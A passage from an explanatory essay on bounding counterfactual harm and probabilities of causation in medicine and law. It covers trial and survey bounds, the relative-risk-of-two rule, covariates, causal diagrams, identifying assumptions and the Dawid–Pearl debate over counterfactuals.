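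| Survey: survive, among those who take it | 70% | 27% |
| Survey: survive, among those who don't | 70% | 70% |
| H from the trial alone | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.21 |
| H from the survey alone | 0 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.72 |
| H from both | 0.21 | 0 |

Among men, 70% survive when they choose whether to take the drug, but only 49% would survive if all of them took it. At least 21% of men must therefore survive only without the drug. The figure can't be higher, because only 21% of men survive without the drug in the trial. So the drug would kill 21% of all men and save 49%.

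Any woman the drug would save either took it and survived or went without it and died. In the survey, these groups make up 18.9% and 9% of women, so the drug can save at most 27.9%. Its average effect, which is the share it saves minus the share it kills, is also 27.9 percentage points, so the drug kills no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a real decision. They add that 70% of men would survive if doctors could find a marker for the 21% of men whom the drug kills and withhold the drug from them.

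Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, trace this precision to a hidden determinism in the invented numbers, which imply that every man would die under the option he rejects. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, which equals the survival rate when every man takes it, so no man who would avoid the drug could survive on it. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, which equals the survival rate when no man takes it, so no man who would choose the drug could survive without it.

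Work building on Dawid and Senn shows that combined data give a single value for H only if choosers and avoiders each have at least one option whose result is certain. Real patients rarely have that certainty. Mueller and Pearl say that the data will not usually give a single value, and that they adjusted one number slightly to get clean results.

Dawid and Senn keep the same trial results but change the survey so that 20% of people take the drug and survive, 50% take it and die, 10% avoid it and survive, and 20% avoid it and die. H then lies between 0 and 0.12. This range is narrower than 0 to 0.21, but we still can't tell whether the drug harms anyone.

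Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) get wider intervals for a vaccine example in *Causes of Effects*. Vaccination raises survival from 37% to 57% among people over 60 and from 45% to 55% among younger people. The trial alone implies that it saves 20% to 57% of the older group and 10% to 55% of the younger. Mueller, Li and Pearl say that adding survey data could change these ranges to 20% to 40% and 40% to 55%, which would give younger people priority. But subtracting the 10-point average effect from the new range for the younger group shows that the vaccine would also kill 30% to 45% of them.

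Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that combined data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when the drug lowers average survival among choosers or among avoiders. The lower ends above reflect this, since s0 − s is positive only if the drug lowers recovery among choosers, and s − s1 only if it would do so among avoiders. In the men's example, the drug lowers survival among avoiders from 70% to zero. An analyst could therefore detect this harm by comparing averages within the two groups, without knowing how any one person would fare both with and without the drug.

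Combining the sources also requires that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that patients who choose the drug respond as they would if a trial had assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on these assumptions, because taking part in a trial affects patients' fears and expectations, and trials recruit by strict health criteria. Dawid and Senn think it is highly implausible that the two sources cover similar people. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial whose two sub-studies had nearly identical protocols but different outcomes for patients on the same drug, lumiracoxib. Analysts can at least check for obvious conflicts. If the sources match, the recovery rate in the trial's treated arm can't be lower than the share of people in the records who took the drug and recovered. A mismatch can make the bounds wrong, which matters most when the interval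 shrinks to a point.

### The courts' rule of doubled risk

Civil courts typically ask whether it is more likely than not that a product caused the plaintiff's illness. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes a common way to answer. Experts compute the relative risk (RR) by dividing the rate of illness among people exposed to the product by the rate among people who were not. If RR is above 2, they infer that the probability of causation is above one half.

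We can derive the rule from the trial-only bounds. With the treatment as the exposure and death as the illness, RR = (1 − s1) / (1 − s0). The lower bound on H is s0 − s1, which is the same as (1 − s1) − (1 − s0). Dividing it by 1 − s1 gives

PN ≥ 1 − (1 − s0) / (1 − s1) = 1 − 1/RR

If the risk ratio is 2, the probability of necessity is at least one half. In an example in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014), exposed people die 2.5 times as often as unexposed people, so the probability of necessity for an exposed person who dies is between 0.6 and 1.

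The derivation assumes no confounding. With confounding, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on PN can be written as 1 − 1/RR plus a correction. In the records from the drug lawsuit, RR is 2/28, so 1 − 1/RR is −13. The correction is 14, so the bound is 1. The rule also assumes that the plaintiff is typical of the people studied. Since researchers only estimate RR, *Causality and Association* (2007) reports a proposal to require that the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval also be above 2.

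Courts have long relied on relative risk. According to Schachtman Law, a litigation blog, the 1994 edition of an evidence manual for American judges linked relative risk to the "50% plus" standard, and defence lawyers quickly began arguing that without a relative risk above 2, a court could not infer that the product caused the plaintiff's illness. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), one of the rulings listed in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk greater than 2. In Britain, according to Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021), the Supreme Court justices expressed differing views on the rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* without rejecting it as a matter of law, and people still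 refer to it.

The defence lawyers' version is mistaken, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on PN. A relative risk above 2 shows that PN is above one half, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that PN is below one half. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg credit this point to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who made it in 1989.

Suppose an exposure raises the rate of a disease from 10% to 15%, so RR is 1.5. It might cause the disease in 10% of people and prevent it in 5%. The exposure would then have caused 10 of every 15 cases among exposed people, so PN would be two thirds. The hospital's drug cuts deaths from 50% to 20%, so RR is 0.4, yet if it is treatment 2, it caused half of the deaths among treated patients.

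A trial alone can show that PN is below one half only if the upper bound on PN is below one half. That requires s0 to be less than half of 1 − s1, so most people would have to fall ill even without the exposure. Population data without further assumptions can therefore never show this for a disease as uncommon as lung cancer. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that a relative risk below 2 does not on its own settle the question either way.

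Greenland and Robins also objected that relative risk ignores timing. An exposure may bring forward an illness that would have occurred later anyway, and *Causality and Association* notes that this biases the relative risk in the defendant's favour. In an example from *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, an exposed person, A, dies during a study, and A's unexposed twin dies later in the same study. A second exposed person and their unexposed twin both survive. One of the two people in each group dies, so the relative risk is 1, even though the exposure caused A to die sooner.

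This matters in law because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the outcome happen earlier. A trial that records only who is alive at the end will therefore miss some harm that a court would recognise, and the bounds on H for that outcome won't include it. According to *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999), treating 1 − 1/RR as the probability of causation is one of the most common errors by expert witnesses and has entered judicial precedents. The two are equal only under further assumptions, such as that the exposure never protects anyone.

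### Ordered and continuous outcomes

The same reasoning extends to outcomes with more than two levels. Suppose the levels are ordered from worst to best, and pick any level t. If a patient does worse on the drug than without it, either the outcome on the drug is below t or the outcome without it is above t. So H can't be more than the sum of those two shares. If the share of patients at or below t is larger with the drug than without it, H must be at least the difference. Trying every level and keeping the tightest limits gives

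max over t of [P(Y1 ≤ t) − P(Y0 ≤ t)] ≤ H ≤ min over t of [P(Y1 < t) + P(Y0 > t)]

where the lower end is zero if no difference is positive. With only death and recovery, these become the bounds we started with.

Sawant and Stensrud give an example that ranks six tuberculosis outcomes from worst to best, starting with death and ending with a cure without side effects. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection, which is worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death.

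The antibiotics harm patients who would have latent tuberculosis without treatment but develop drug-resistant tuberculosis with it. Their share, H, is at most one half, which happens if everyone who develops the resistant infection would otherwise have had latent disease. It is at least one third, which happens if everyone who would have died untreated develops the resistant infection instead. So the trial shows that the antibiotics harm at least a third of patients and benefit at least half.

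If we also count how much worse off each patient is, as the utility-based definition of harm does, the bounds apply to expected harm instead. Sawant and Stensrud number the outcomes from 1 to 6, so going from latent to drug-resistant tuberculosis is a loss of two points. Expected harm is then between 2/3 and 1 point per patient, and the same two pairings give these bounds.

Zhang and colleagues express sharp bounds on a counterfactual probability as the solutions of a polynomial program. Their method handles any finite number of outcome levels and any mix of trials and observational records. Solving the program exactly can take exponentially long, so they approximate the bounds by random sampling. Sawant and Stensrud warn that, for a single treatment with more than two outcomes, results about counterfactual harm tend to be uninformative under plausible assumptions.

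*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) and *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes* (2024) extend the theory of the probability of necessity to ordered outcomes. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends it to continuous ones. Its sharp bounds assume that there is no confounding and that the treatment moves everyone's outcome in the same direction, if at all. The paper tightens these bounds further with a copula, a function that describes how the two potential outcomes depend on each other. No trial measures that dependence, so the analyst has to bring in information about it from elsewhere.

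## Covariates and assumptions that narrow the interval

The hospital's trial shows only that the drug's harm rate is between 0 and 0.2. The hospital can narrow that range by measuring more about its patients or by assuming something about how each patient's two potential outcomes are related. Measurements can narrow it surprisingly far. Assumptions can immediately reduce it to a single number, but several common ones give zero regardless of which of the two treatments the drug is.

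### Measuring patients before treatment

Suppose a blood test taken before treatment identifies the robust patients, who would survive the disease untreated. The hospital repeats its trial with both treatments and counts the results separately for robust patients and for the rest.

| | Robust patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Recover untreated | 100% | 0% |
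| Recover on treatment 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Recover on treatment 2 | 80% | 80% |

Everyone in the second group dies without treatment, so neither treatment can harm them. Every robust patient survives without treatment, so any robust patient who dies on a treatment dies because of it. H is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2.

Statisticians call such characteristics covariates. In *What's the Harm?*, Nathan Kallus works out how much they reveal about H in general. Let s0(x) and s1(x) be the recovery rates, without and with the drug, among patients with characteristics x. The limits from a trial apply inside each group, and averaging them over all patients gives

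E[max(0, s0(X) − s1(X))] ≤ H ≤ E[min(s0(X), 1 − s1(X))]

where E stands for the average. Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp. The width of the interval is the average, over patients, of the smallest of s0(x), 1 − s0(x), s1(x) and 1 − s1(x). So a covariate helps when it makes the outcome more predictable in at least one arm, and H is a single number only if, in practically every group, the outcome in one arm is certain.

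An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose the blood test is right for 90% of robust patients and 90% of the others. Among patients who test positive, 90% recover untreated and 80% recover on treatment 2, so treatment 2 harms between 10% and 20% of them. Among those who test negative, only 10% recover untreated, so it harms at most 10% of them. The two groups are equally large, so treatment 2 harms between 5% and 15% of patients overall.

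| Test before the trial | H for treatment 1 | H for treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Robustness, right 90% of the time | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Robustness, always right | 0 | 0.1 |
| Allergy to treatment 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Resistance to treatment 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

The last row shows that measuring a medically relevant covariate may not help. Resistance determines whether treatment 1 works, but even a perfect test for it would not narrow the interval for harm. Among resistant patients, who make up 40% of all patients, half recover in each arm, so the drug could be harming anywhere from none to half of them.

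### Why extra detail never widens the bounds

The trial-only bounds allow any pairing of untreated and treated outcomes that fits the two overall recovery rates. Once the hospital knows each patient's group, the pairing must also fit the recovery rates within each group. This added requirement can only rule out pairings.

The arithmetic gives the same answer. For treatment 2, the limits s0 and 1 − s1 are 1 and 0.2 among robust patients, and 0 and 0.2 among the others. Taking the smaller limit in each group and then averaging gives (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. Averaging first and then taking the smaller limit gives min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. An average of minimums can't exceed the minimum of the averages, and at the lower end of the interval, an average of maximums can't be less than the maximum of the averages. Both facts follow from Jensen's inequality, which Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) use to derive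 the same result for outcomes with many levels in *Path-specific harm decomposition*.

This guarantee assumes that the recovery rates are known exactly. Analysts have to estimate them from trial data, and with many covariates the groups soon contain one patient each, so they fit a statistical model instead. Kallus designs an estimator whose mistakes mostly widen the interval. The upper end depends on which of the two limits is smaller for each kind of patient. If the model picks the wrong limit, the estimated upper end is too high, and wrong picks at the lower end make it too low. Sampling error remains, and the method still needs a correct model of either recovery or who gets treated, but in a randomised trial the investigators know how treatment was assigned.

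### Two tests of the method

Kallus first tries the bounds on simulated people with seven covariates, varying how well the covariates predict the outcome. When they predict nothing, everyone has a 50% chance of a good outcome in either arm, and H can be anything from 0 to 0.5. As the covariates become more predictive, the interval shrinks towards 0.25. At that extreme, a quarter of people do well either way, a quarter do badly either way, a quarter do well only if treated and a quarter do well only if untreated. At the settings in between, H has no true value to compare with the bounds, because the simulation specifies only the chance of a good outcome in each arm, not how often the same person would do well in both.

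His second test uses data from a French experiment on help for unemployed people. The experiment compared standard benefits, counselling from a public agency and counselling from private firms, and measured whether people found a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raises the average rate of re-employment, so a policymaker who wanted to save money might well make the switch. The lower bound on the share of people harmed is zero without covariates, but using characteristics recorded before the programme raises both the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval above zero. The same happens for a switch from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The covariates predicted re-employment rather poorly, but they were enough to establish that each of these changes would stop some people from finding a job within six months.

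The lower bound is positive exactly when some identifiable group does worse on average under the new option. It equals the average loss in those groups, weighted by their size. So covariates can prove harm by revealing such a group, but they can't rule harm out unless outcomes are almost certain. They also don't identify the individuals harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups that do worse on average and warns that the result applies only to the population in the study.

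Covariates can also change the decision. With the perfect robustness test, the hospital could give treatment 2 only to patients who aren't robust. Recovery would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, and nobody would be harmed. Kallus shows that when every group gets the option with the better average for that group, the data are always consistent with nobody having done better on the other option, but they are usually not enough to confirm it.

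### What a causal diagram adds

In a causal diagram, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Mueller and colleagues show that such a diagram can narrow the bounds even when analysts already know the average effect. They bound B, the share who recover only if treated, and subtracting the average effect from any bound on B gives a bound on H.

In one of their examples, 700 patients choose whether to take a drug.

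| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 of 110 | 13 of 120 |
| Men | 313 of 354 | 114 of 116 |
| All | 314 of 464 (68%) | 127 of 236 (54%) |

The drug does worse than no drug among both women and men. It looks better overall, in the last row that the manufacturer cites, because men recover more often and also take the drug more often. If the diagram is correct and sex is the only thing that affects both the choice and the recovery, analysts can work out the average effect from these records. Recovery would be 59.7% if everyone took the drug, compared with 69.6% if no one did.

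Without using sex any further, Mueller and colleagues find that B lies between 0 and 0.297, so the drug might still have saved many people. Bounding B within each sex reduces the upper end to about 0.015, which they round to 0.01. Almost no women recover on the drug, and almost all men recover without it, so the drug could have saved hardly anyone. The range for harm shrinks from roughly 0.10 to 0.40 to between 0.10 and 0.11. This narrower range depends on the assumption that no hidden factor influences both choice and recovery, which we can't verify from the records.

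A diagram can also help when the extra variable comes after treatment. Suppose a drug affects recovery only by changing whether a patient gets acute inflammation. Inflammation occurs in 10% of patients with the drug and 10% without it, and the recovery rate is 50% both for patients who have inflammation and for those who don't. From the trial alone, B could be as high as 0.5. But a patient whose inflammation would be the same either way must have the same outcome either way, because the drug has no other route. The drug can cause inflammation in at most 10% of patients and prevent it in at most 10%. It can save at most half of each group, so B is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The average effect is zero, so H can't exceed 0.1 either.

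We can test part of this diagram. If the drug works only through inflammation, and nothing hidden affects both inflammation and recovery, then among patients with inflammation, those on the drug should recover as often as those off it. A difference in recovery rates would refute the diagram, but equal rates wouldn't prove it.

Mueller and colleagues also generated 100,000 random sets of probabilities for each of four diagrams with measured covariates. Using the diagram reduced the average width of the interval for B to 0.166 in all four cases, from between 0.219 and 0.483 without it. Covariates in real data may be far less informative than these randomly generated ones.

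The interval also depends on what is known about the individual. In another of their examples, a vaccine raises survival from 20% to 75% in people of one ancestry and lowers it from 60% to 25% in people of another, and each ancestry makes up half of the population. For someone who doesn't know their ancestry, the chance that the vaccine would kill them is between 0.175 and 0.4. For someone who does, it is between 0 and 0.2 if they have the first ancestry and between 0.35 and 0.6 if they have the second. All of these intervals are correct, and a patient should use the one for the group they know they belong to.

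Measuring an intermediate variable also lets analysts bound harm along one causal path at a time, as in the punch that spared Carlson a worse injury. Yan and colleagues define direct harm as the harm a treatment would do if the intermediate variable, such as toxicity, stayed at its untreated level, and indirect harm as the harm it does by changing that variable. In one of their examples, the treatment harms half the population directly but gives them an indirect benefit that cancels the harm, and the reverse happens for the other half. Total harm is then zero, although each path harms half the people. Neither kind of harm can be identified from a trial, and bounding them requires the strong assumption that no unmeasured variable affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome.

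### A general bounding algorithm

The polynomial program of Zhang and colleagues removes the need to work out a new formula for every diagram. Suppose the hospital can only offer the drug, patients may decline, and nobody can get it without an offer. Hidden factors may influence both whether patients accept and whether they recover. A person can respond to an offer in four possible ways (always take the drug, never take it, take it only if offered, take it only if not offered) and to the drug in four ways. Sixteen kinds of people are therefore enough to describe the population, however complicated the hidden factors are. The program finds the smallest and largest H among all the shares of these kinds that reproduce the data.

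Suppose 80% of patients accept the drug, and both accepters and decliners recover half of the time untreated, while 80% of accepters recover on the drug. The harm rate among accepters is then between 0 and 0.2. Decliners never take the drug, so their harm rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Overall, H lies between 0 and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26. This interval is wider than in the original trial because refusals lose information.

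In diagrams with several separate hidden causes, the probability of any result is a sum of products of unknown shares, so the problem is no longer linear and calculating the interval by hand is impractical. The algorithm's answer still depends on the diagram being correct. If the diagram leaves out an arrow that should be there, the interval may be narrow but wrong.

### Assumptions that give a single number

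Analysts often want one number instead of an interval, and they can get it by assuming a joint distribution for the two potential outcomes. Every H between 0 and 0.2 fits the hospital's trial, so the data can rule out an assumed value in that range only if covariates or records of patients' choices narrow the interval enough to exclude it.

| Assumption | H for the hospital's drug | Correct for |
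|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: the drug never makes anyone worse off | 0 | Treatment 1 |
| Equal ranking of people with and without the drug | 0 | Treatment 1 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0 | Treatment 1 |
| Independence of the two outcomes | 0.1 | Treatment 2 |

**Monotonicity** in the helpful direction means that Y1 ≥ Y0 for every patient, so H is zero by definition, whatever the trial found. An analyst who wants to know whether a drug harms anyone can't assume this, because it already implies that the drug harms no one. Kallus makes the same criticism of fairness research, some of it his own, that assumes a known limit on the harm, possibly zero, although he thinks the assumption is appropriate in that context.

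Assuming instead that the drug never helps anyone gives H = s0 − s1. For the hospital's drug this would be −0.3, which is impossible, so the trial refutes the assumption. When an exposure does lower the recovery rate, the assumption gives the smallest harm rate compatible with the trial. Monotonicity in either direction therefore gives the lower end of the interval when the trial doesn't refute it, which is worrying if the assumption is meant to protect people.

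Data refute helpful monotonicity when they push the lower bound above zero. That happens if some group recovers less often on the drug, or if patients who choose their own treatment do worse than they would if nobody took the drug, or better than they would if everyone did. The blood test that is right 90% of the time refutes it for treatment 2, by showing that H is at least 0.05. No data will refute it for treatment 1, because it is true for treatment 1. But a trial that fails to refute it doesn't confirm it. The best grounds for believing it are biological, such as knowing that a drug acts only on the disease and has no side effects.

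Rank preservation is the assumption that people keep the same rank, from worst to best outcome, whichever action the agent takes. For example, if patients are ranked by underlying health, the healthiest 50% might recover without a drug and the healthiest 80% with it. Everyone who recovers without the drug then also recovers with it, so the drug harms no one and H is 0. When there are only two possible outcomes, rank preservation is the same as monotonicity in whichever direction the average moves.

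With more outcomes they can differ. In the earlier tuberculosis example, suppose patients keep their ranks when they take the antibiotics. The lowest sixth then benefit, going from death to drug-resistant infection. The next third are harmed, going from latent disease to resistant infection, and everyone else is cured. H is 1/3, again the lower end of the range. But rank preservation doesn't always give the lower end. If a drug lowered every rank's score by one point on a long scale, the assumption would imply that the drug harmed everybody, even though the trial might be compatible with harm to only a few.

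Covariates allow a partial check of equal ranking, the assumption that patients keep their ranks. If it holds, any group that investigators can identify before treatment should occupy the same ranks in both arms. Robust patients fill the top half without treatment, so none of them should be among the bottom fifth who die on treatment 2. But half of those who die are robust, which refutes equal ranking for treatment 2.

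**Independence.** If knowing whether a patient would recover untreated does not help predict whether they would recover on the drug, then H = s0 × (1 − s1) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that a death on the drug was due to it (PN) is then s0, or one half. A trial that records only outcomes cannot refute this assumption, because the product always lies within the bounds on H.

Independence is hard to believe for most diseases. Both outcomes depend on the same person's genes and severity of illness, so patients who would do well untreated should tend to do well treated. Some argue that independence follows from a causal model complete enough to list every relevant cause, but without such a model it is an extra assumption. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the patients. For treatment 1, assuming independence across all patients gives an H of 0.1. Assuming it within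 the two groups defined by the 90% accurate blood test gives 0.036, and with the perfect test it gives the correct value, 0. The imperfect test already limits H to at most 0.07, which rules out 0.1.

**The Gumbel-max model.** Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a model for categorical outcomes, which they use to examine what a machine-learned treatment policy would have done differently for each patient. Each person has a random score for every possible outcome, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed, bell-shaped distribution. The person's outcome under an action is the one with the largest sum of its score and the logarithm of its probability under that action. This rule reproduces the outcome probabilities exactly. Using the same scores for both actions determines how each person's two potential outcomes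 are paired.

With two outcomes, a patient recovers if the score for death minus the score for recovery is below log(s / (1 − s)), where s is the recovery rate. That threshold is 0 without the drug and about 1.39 with it. Anyone who would recover without the drug would therefore also recover with it, so H is 0, as under monotonicity.

With three outcomes, the model no longer gives the same result as the simpler assumptions. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 25% and raises the rate of survival with a disability from 25% to 50%, while 25% of patients recover fully in both arms.

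| | H |
|---|---|
| Bounds from the trial | 0 to 0.5 |
| Equal ranking | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.05 |
| Independence | 0.25 |

In the Gumbel-max model, a person's outcome can switch from one category to another only if the action raises the probability of the new category by a larger factor than that of the old one. Here the drug doubles the chance of disability and doesn't change the chance of full recovery. Under the model, some patients who would have recovered fully therefore become disabled instead, and their share is 5%. Nothing in the trial favours 5% over 0 or 25%, though the rule sounds sensible. Since the model can fit any set of outcome rates, a trial of the outcome alone cannot refute it.

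### Sensitivity parameters

Rather than commit to one pairing, an analyst can put the unknown part into a number, called a sensitivity parameter, and see how the answer changes with it. For the hospital's drug, let ρ be the correlation between the two potential outcomes. Then

H = s0(1 − s1) − ρ × √(s0(1 − s0) s1(1 − s1)) = 0.1 − 0.2ρ

Treatment 2 has ρ = 0 and treatment 1 has ρ = 0.5, the highest value that the recovery rates allow. The lowest possible value is −0.5, which gives H = 0.2. A doctor who claims that the drug harms at most 5% of patients must defend a correlation of at least 0.25. The trial data can't show whether the correlation is that high, but the assumption behind the claim is now explicit.

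Sensitivity parameters can also deal with confounding. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, imagines a disease for which members of a minority group get treated more often and also survive more often. The law forbids recording anyone's group. From the records alone, H is between 0 and 0.22. Suppose an epidemiologist is confident that no more than 40% of any group would survive without treatment. In the records, 24% of people got the treatment, and 8.4% went without it and survived. So at most 0.084 + 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.18 of people would survive untreated, and H is at most 0.18. If the epidemiologist could see everyone's group, the upper bound would be 0.12.

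Peña then scores the treatment by giving each person it saves 1 point and each person it kills −1.5. The parameters imply that B is at least 0.15, that H is at most 0.18, and that B exceeds H by at least 0.15. If H is 0.18, B is therefore at least 0.33, so the worst possible score is 0.33 − 1.5 × 0.18 = +0.06. Peña gives the corrected worst case as −0.06, but the positive value means that the treatment does net good on these assumptions. Combining the lowest B with the highest H would give 0.15 − 0.27 = −0.12, but those values can't occur together. Ignoring the link between the bounds on benefit and harm can therefore make a good treatment look harmful.

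### The aripiprazole dose study

Richens and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a real drug, aripiprazole, which treats psychosis. They use a published model of how the dose affects symptoms, which other researchers had fitted to the results of several randomised trials. For a daily dose of a milligrams, a patient's improvement on a standard symptom scale is

y = θ1 a + θ2 f(a) + ε

where f is a smooth curve that makes the benefit level off and then fall as the dose rises. The response coefficients θ1 and θ2 vary randomly, and the noise term ε covers everything else that changes a patient's symptoms. The default action is a dose of zero.

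The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. Richens and colleagues account for harm by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the average effect, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 100, the best dose is 17.3 mg. They also report that lowering the dose from 19.3 mg can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%, or cut harm by 50% while reducing the effect by 0.2%. They conclude that maximising the average effect while ignoring harm will often lead to extreme levels of harm.

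The absolute reduction in harm is small. With the model's parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. A 90% cut in expected harm therefore prevents less than 0.005 points of harm per patient and lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points. Only an agent with a harm aversion above about 45 would make that trade.

The bigger difficulty is that the harm calculation uses the same noise term ε for a patient's improvement on the drug and at zero dose. Improvement at zero dose is just ε, so subtracting it from improvement on the drug removes the noise and leaves θ1 a + θ2 f(a). At 19.3 mg, this difference has a mean of 10.4 points and a standard deviation of about 3.9, and it is negative for only 0.4% of patients.

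Suppose instead that each patient would have had a new, independent draw of noise at zero dose, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. The distribution of improvement at every dose stays the same, so the two versions predict the same results for any trial that gives each patient one dose, but they lead to very different conclusions about harm.

| | Same noise in both worlds | Fresh noise in each world |
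|---|---|---|
| Patients worse off at 19.3 mg than untreated | 0.4% | 24% |
| Expected harm at 19.3 mg | 0.005 points | 2.07 points |
| Cut in harm from lowering the dose to 16.3 mg | 90% | 0.5% |
| Best dose at harm aversion 100 | 17.3 mg | No drug |

The last row follows because, with fresh noise, every nonzero dose has an expected harm of at least 2 points. At λ = 100 this outweighs any improvement from the drug, while a dose of zero has no harm compared with itself. So with the same trials and the same harm aversion, one agent cuts the dose by a tenth and another withholds the drug. Without any assumption about the noise, the distributions at the two doses allow the share of patients worse off at 19.3 mg to be anywhere from practically zero to about 62%.

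The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. A patient whose illness was about to improve anyway would probably have improved at either dose, which supports using the same noise for both. Other parts of the noise, such as a bad week or a lenient rater, might well have been different at the other dose. Some of that isn't harm, because a scoring error leaves the patient no worse off. The 90% figure also depends on the assumption that the coefficients θ1 and θ2 describe differences between patients, but random effects in a meta-analysis usually describe how average results vary between trials.

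## Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

The two columns of the aripiprazole table differ only in whether they assume a patient's noise at zero dose would have been the same as on the drug. The trials can't show whether it would have been, and some statisticians doubt that there is a fact about this.

Suppose a patient took the hospital's unlabelled drug and died. On one view, there is a fact about whether he would have recovered without the drug, but we don't know it. The harm rate then has a true value between 0 and 0.2, and the interval reflects our uncertainty about that value. On the other view, there is no such fact. The interval then only shows the harm rates that different assumptions produce, and no medical discovery would identify the correct one. Wingårdh's claim that most victims of harm would not determinately have been better off without it is a version of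 the second view.

### Dawid's case against counterfactual pairs

The statistician Philip Dawid argued against relying on such pairs of outcomes in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). He starts from the undisputed fact that we can never observe both outcomes for the same patient. Anyone who prefers model 1 of the hospital's drug to model 2 therefore relies on something other than the trial.

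When we write down the pair anyway, we assume that every patient has a fixed Y0 and a fixed Y1, so the result of a treatment the patient never receives is settled before anyone chooses. Dawid objects to this assumption and calls this attitude fatalism. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, describes the objection as a complaint about metaphysical assumptions that have no empirical warrant.

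Dawid's last premise is that decisions don't need the pair. A doctor choosing between the drug and no treatment needs the chance of recovery under each, and the trial supplies both. He concludes that we can do causal inference without counterfactuals.

Claims about the pair can have content even though we can't observe it. For example, a trial in which a drug lowers the recovery rate refutes the claim that the drug harms nobody. Dawid could reply that we already know this from the fall in the average, but he would still have to explain why none of the remaining values in the interval is the true one. The premise about decisions holds for a doctor who cares only about recovery rates, but a doctor who prefers treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills people who would have lived cares about the pair. Dawid and Senn have also joined the separate dispute over whether she should. A court that asks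 whether a drug caused a particular death can't replace that question with one about averages either.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl accepts that his counterfactuals require outcomes to be fixed, and he defends the assumption. He prefers what he calls "Laplace's quasi-deterministic conception of causality", after the physicist who held that the present state of the world determines its future. In a passage that Beckers quotes, Tian and Pearl say that the background factors include each person's physiology, history and state of mind, and the time and manner of the exposure. They say that these factors together determine the outcome, and that probability enters only because we don't know them.

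The running example works this way, because a patient's robustness, resistance and allergy leave nothing to chance.

When a model still contains chance, Pearl adds a "response variable", whose possible values are all the ways the outcome could depend on its causes. For one drug and two possible outcomes, these are the four response types. Anyone can make a probabilistic model deterministic this way.

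Beckers asks what a response variable stands for. Pearl has written that its value may be the identity of a unit, such as a person's name, or the set of personal characteristics that matter for the outcome. A name explains nothing, because calling a patient the type that recovers only if untreated just restates the counterfactual. If the value is a set of characteristics, anyone who measured enough of them could predict every outcome without error. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez, whom Beckers quotes, call this "a very strong assumption of determinism".

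Beckers also argues that a deterministic world can look random at the level of description people use, and that adding variables won't always fix this. Suppose U is the finest possible description of a patient, and it determines which of three outcomes occurs. Doctors record only whether U has one particular value, u′. If it does, they know the outcome, but otherwise the outcome still looks random to them. To remove that randomness, they would need to record a second property that can vary separately from the first, even among patients for whom U is u′. But then u′ would cover several distinct conditions, which is impossible if U is already the finest description.

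An obvious answer is that a doctor who could measure U would stop using the cruder variable. Beckers replies that we have no independent test of which variables are the right ones. He adds that terms such as "civil war" and "inflation" can name causes even though nobody has decided how to translate them into microscopic facts. This second point seems stronger for social or economic harms than for death.

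### A probability under each action

We can also give each person a chance of a good outcome under each action instead of a fixed outcome. Let p0 be a patient's chance of recovering under the default and p1 the chance under the action. Then a patient who died on the drug would have recovered without it with probability p0. Outcomes defined this way are called stochastic potential outcomes, and Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, credit them to Greenland (1987) and to VanderWeele and Robins (2012). VanderWeele and Robins apply the idea to sets of conditions that together suffice for an outcome. They attach to each set a random variable that determines whether the set is sufficient for a given person on a given occasion.

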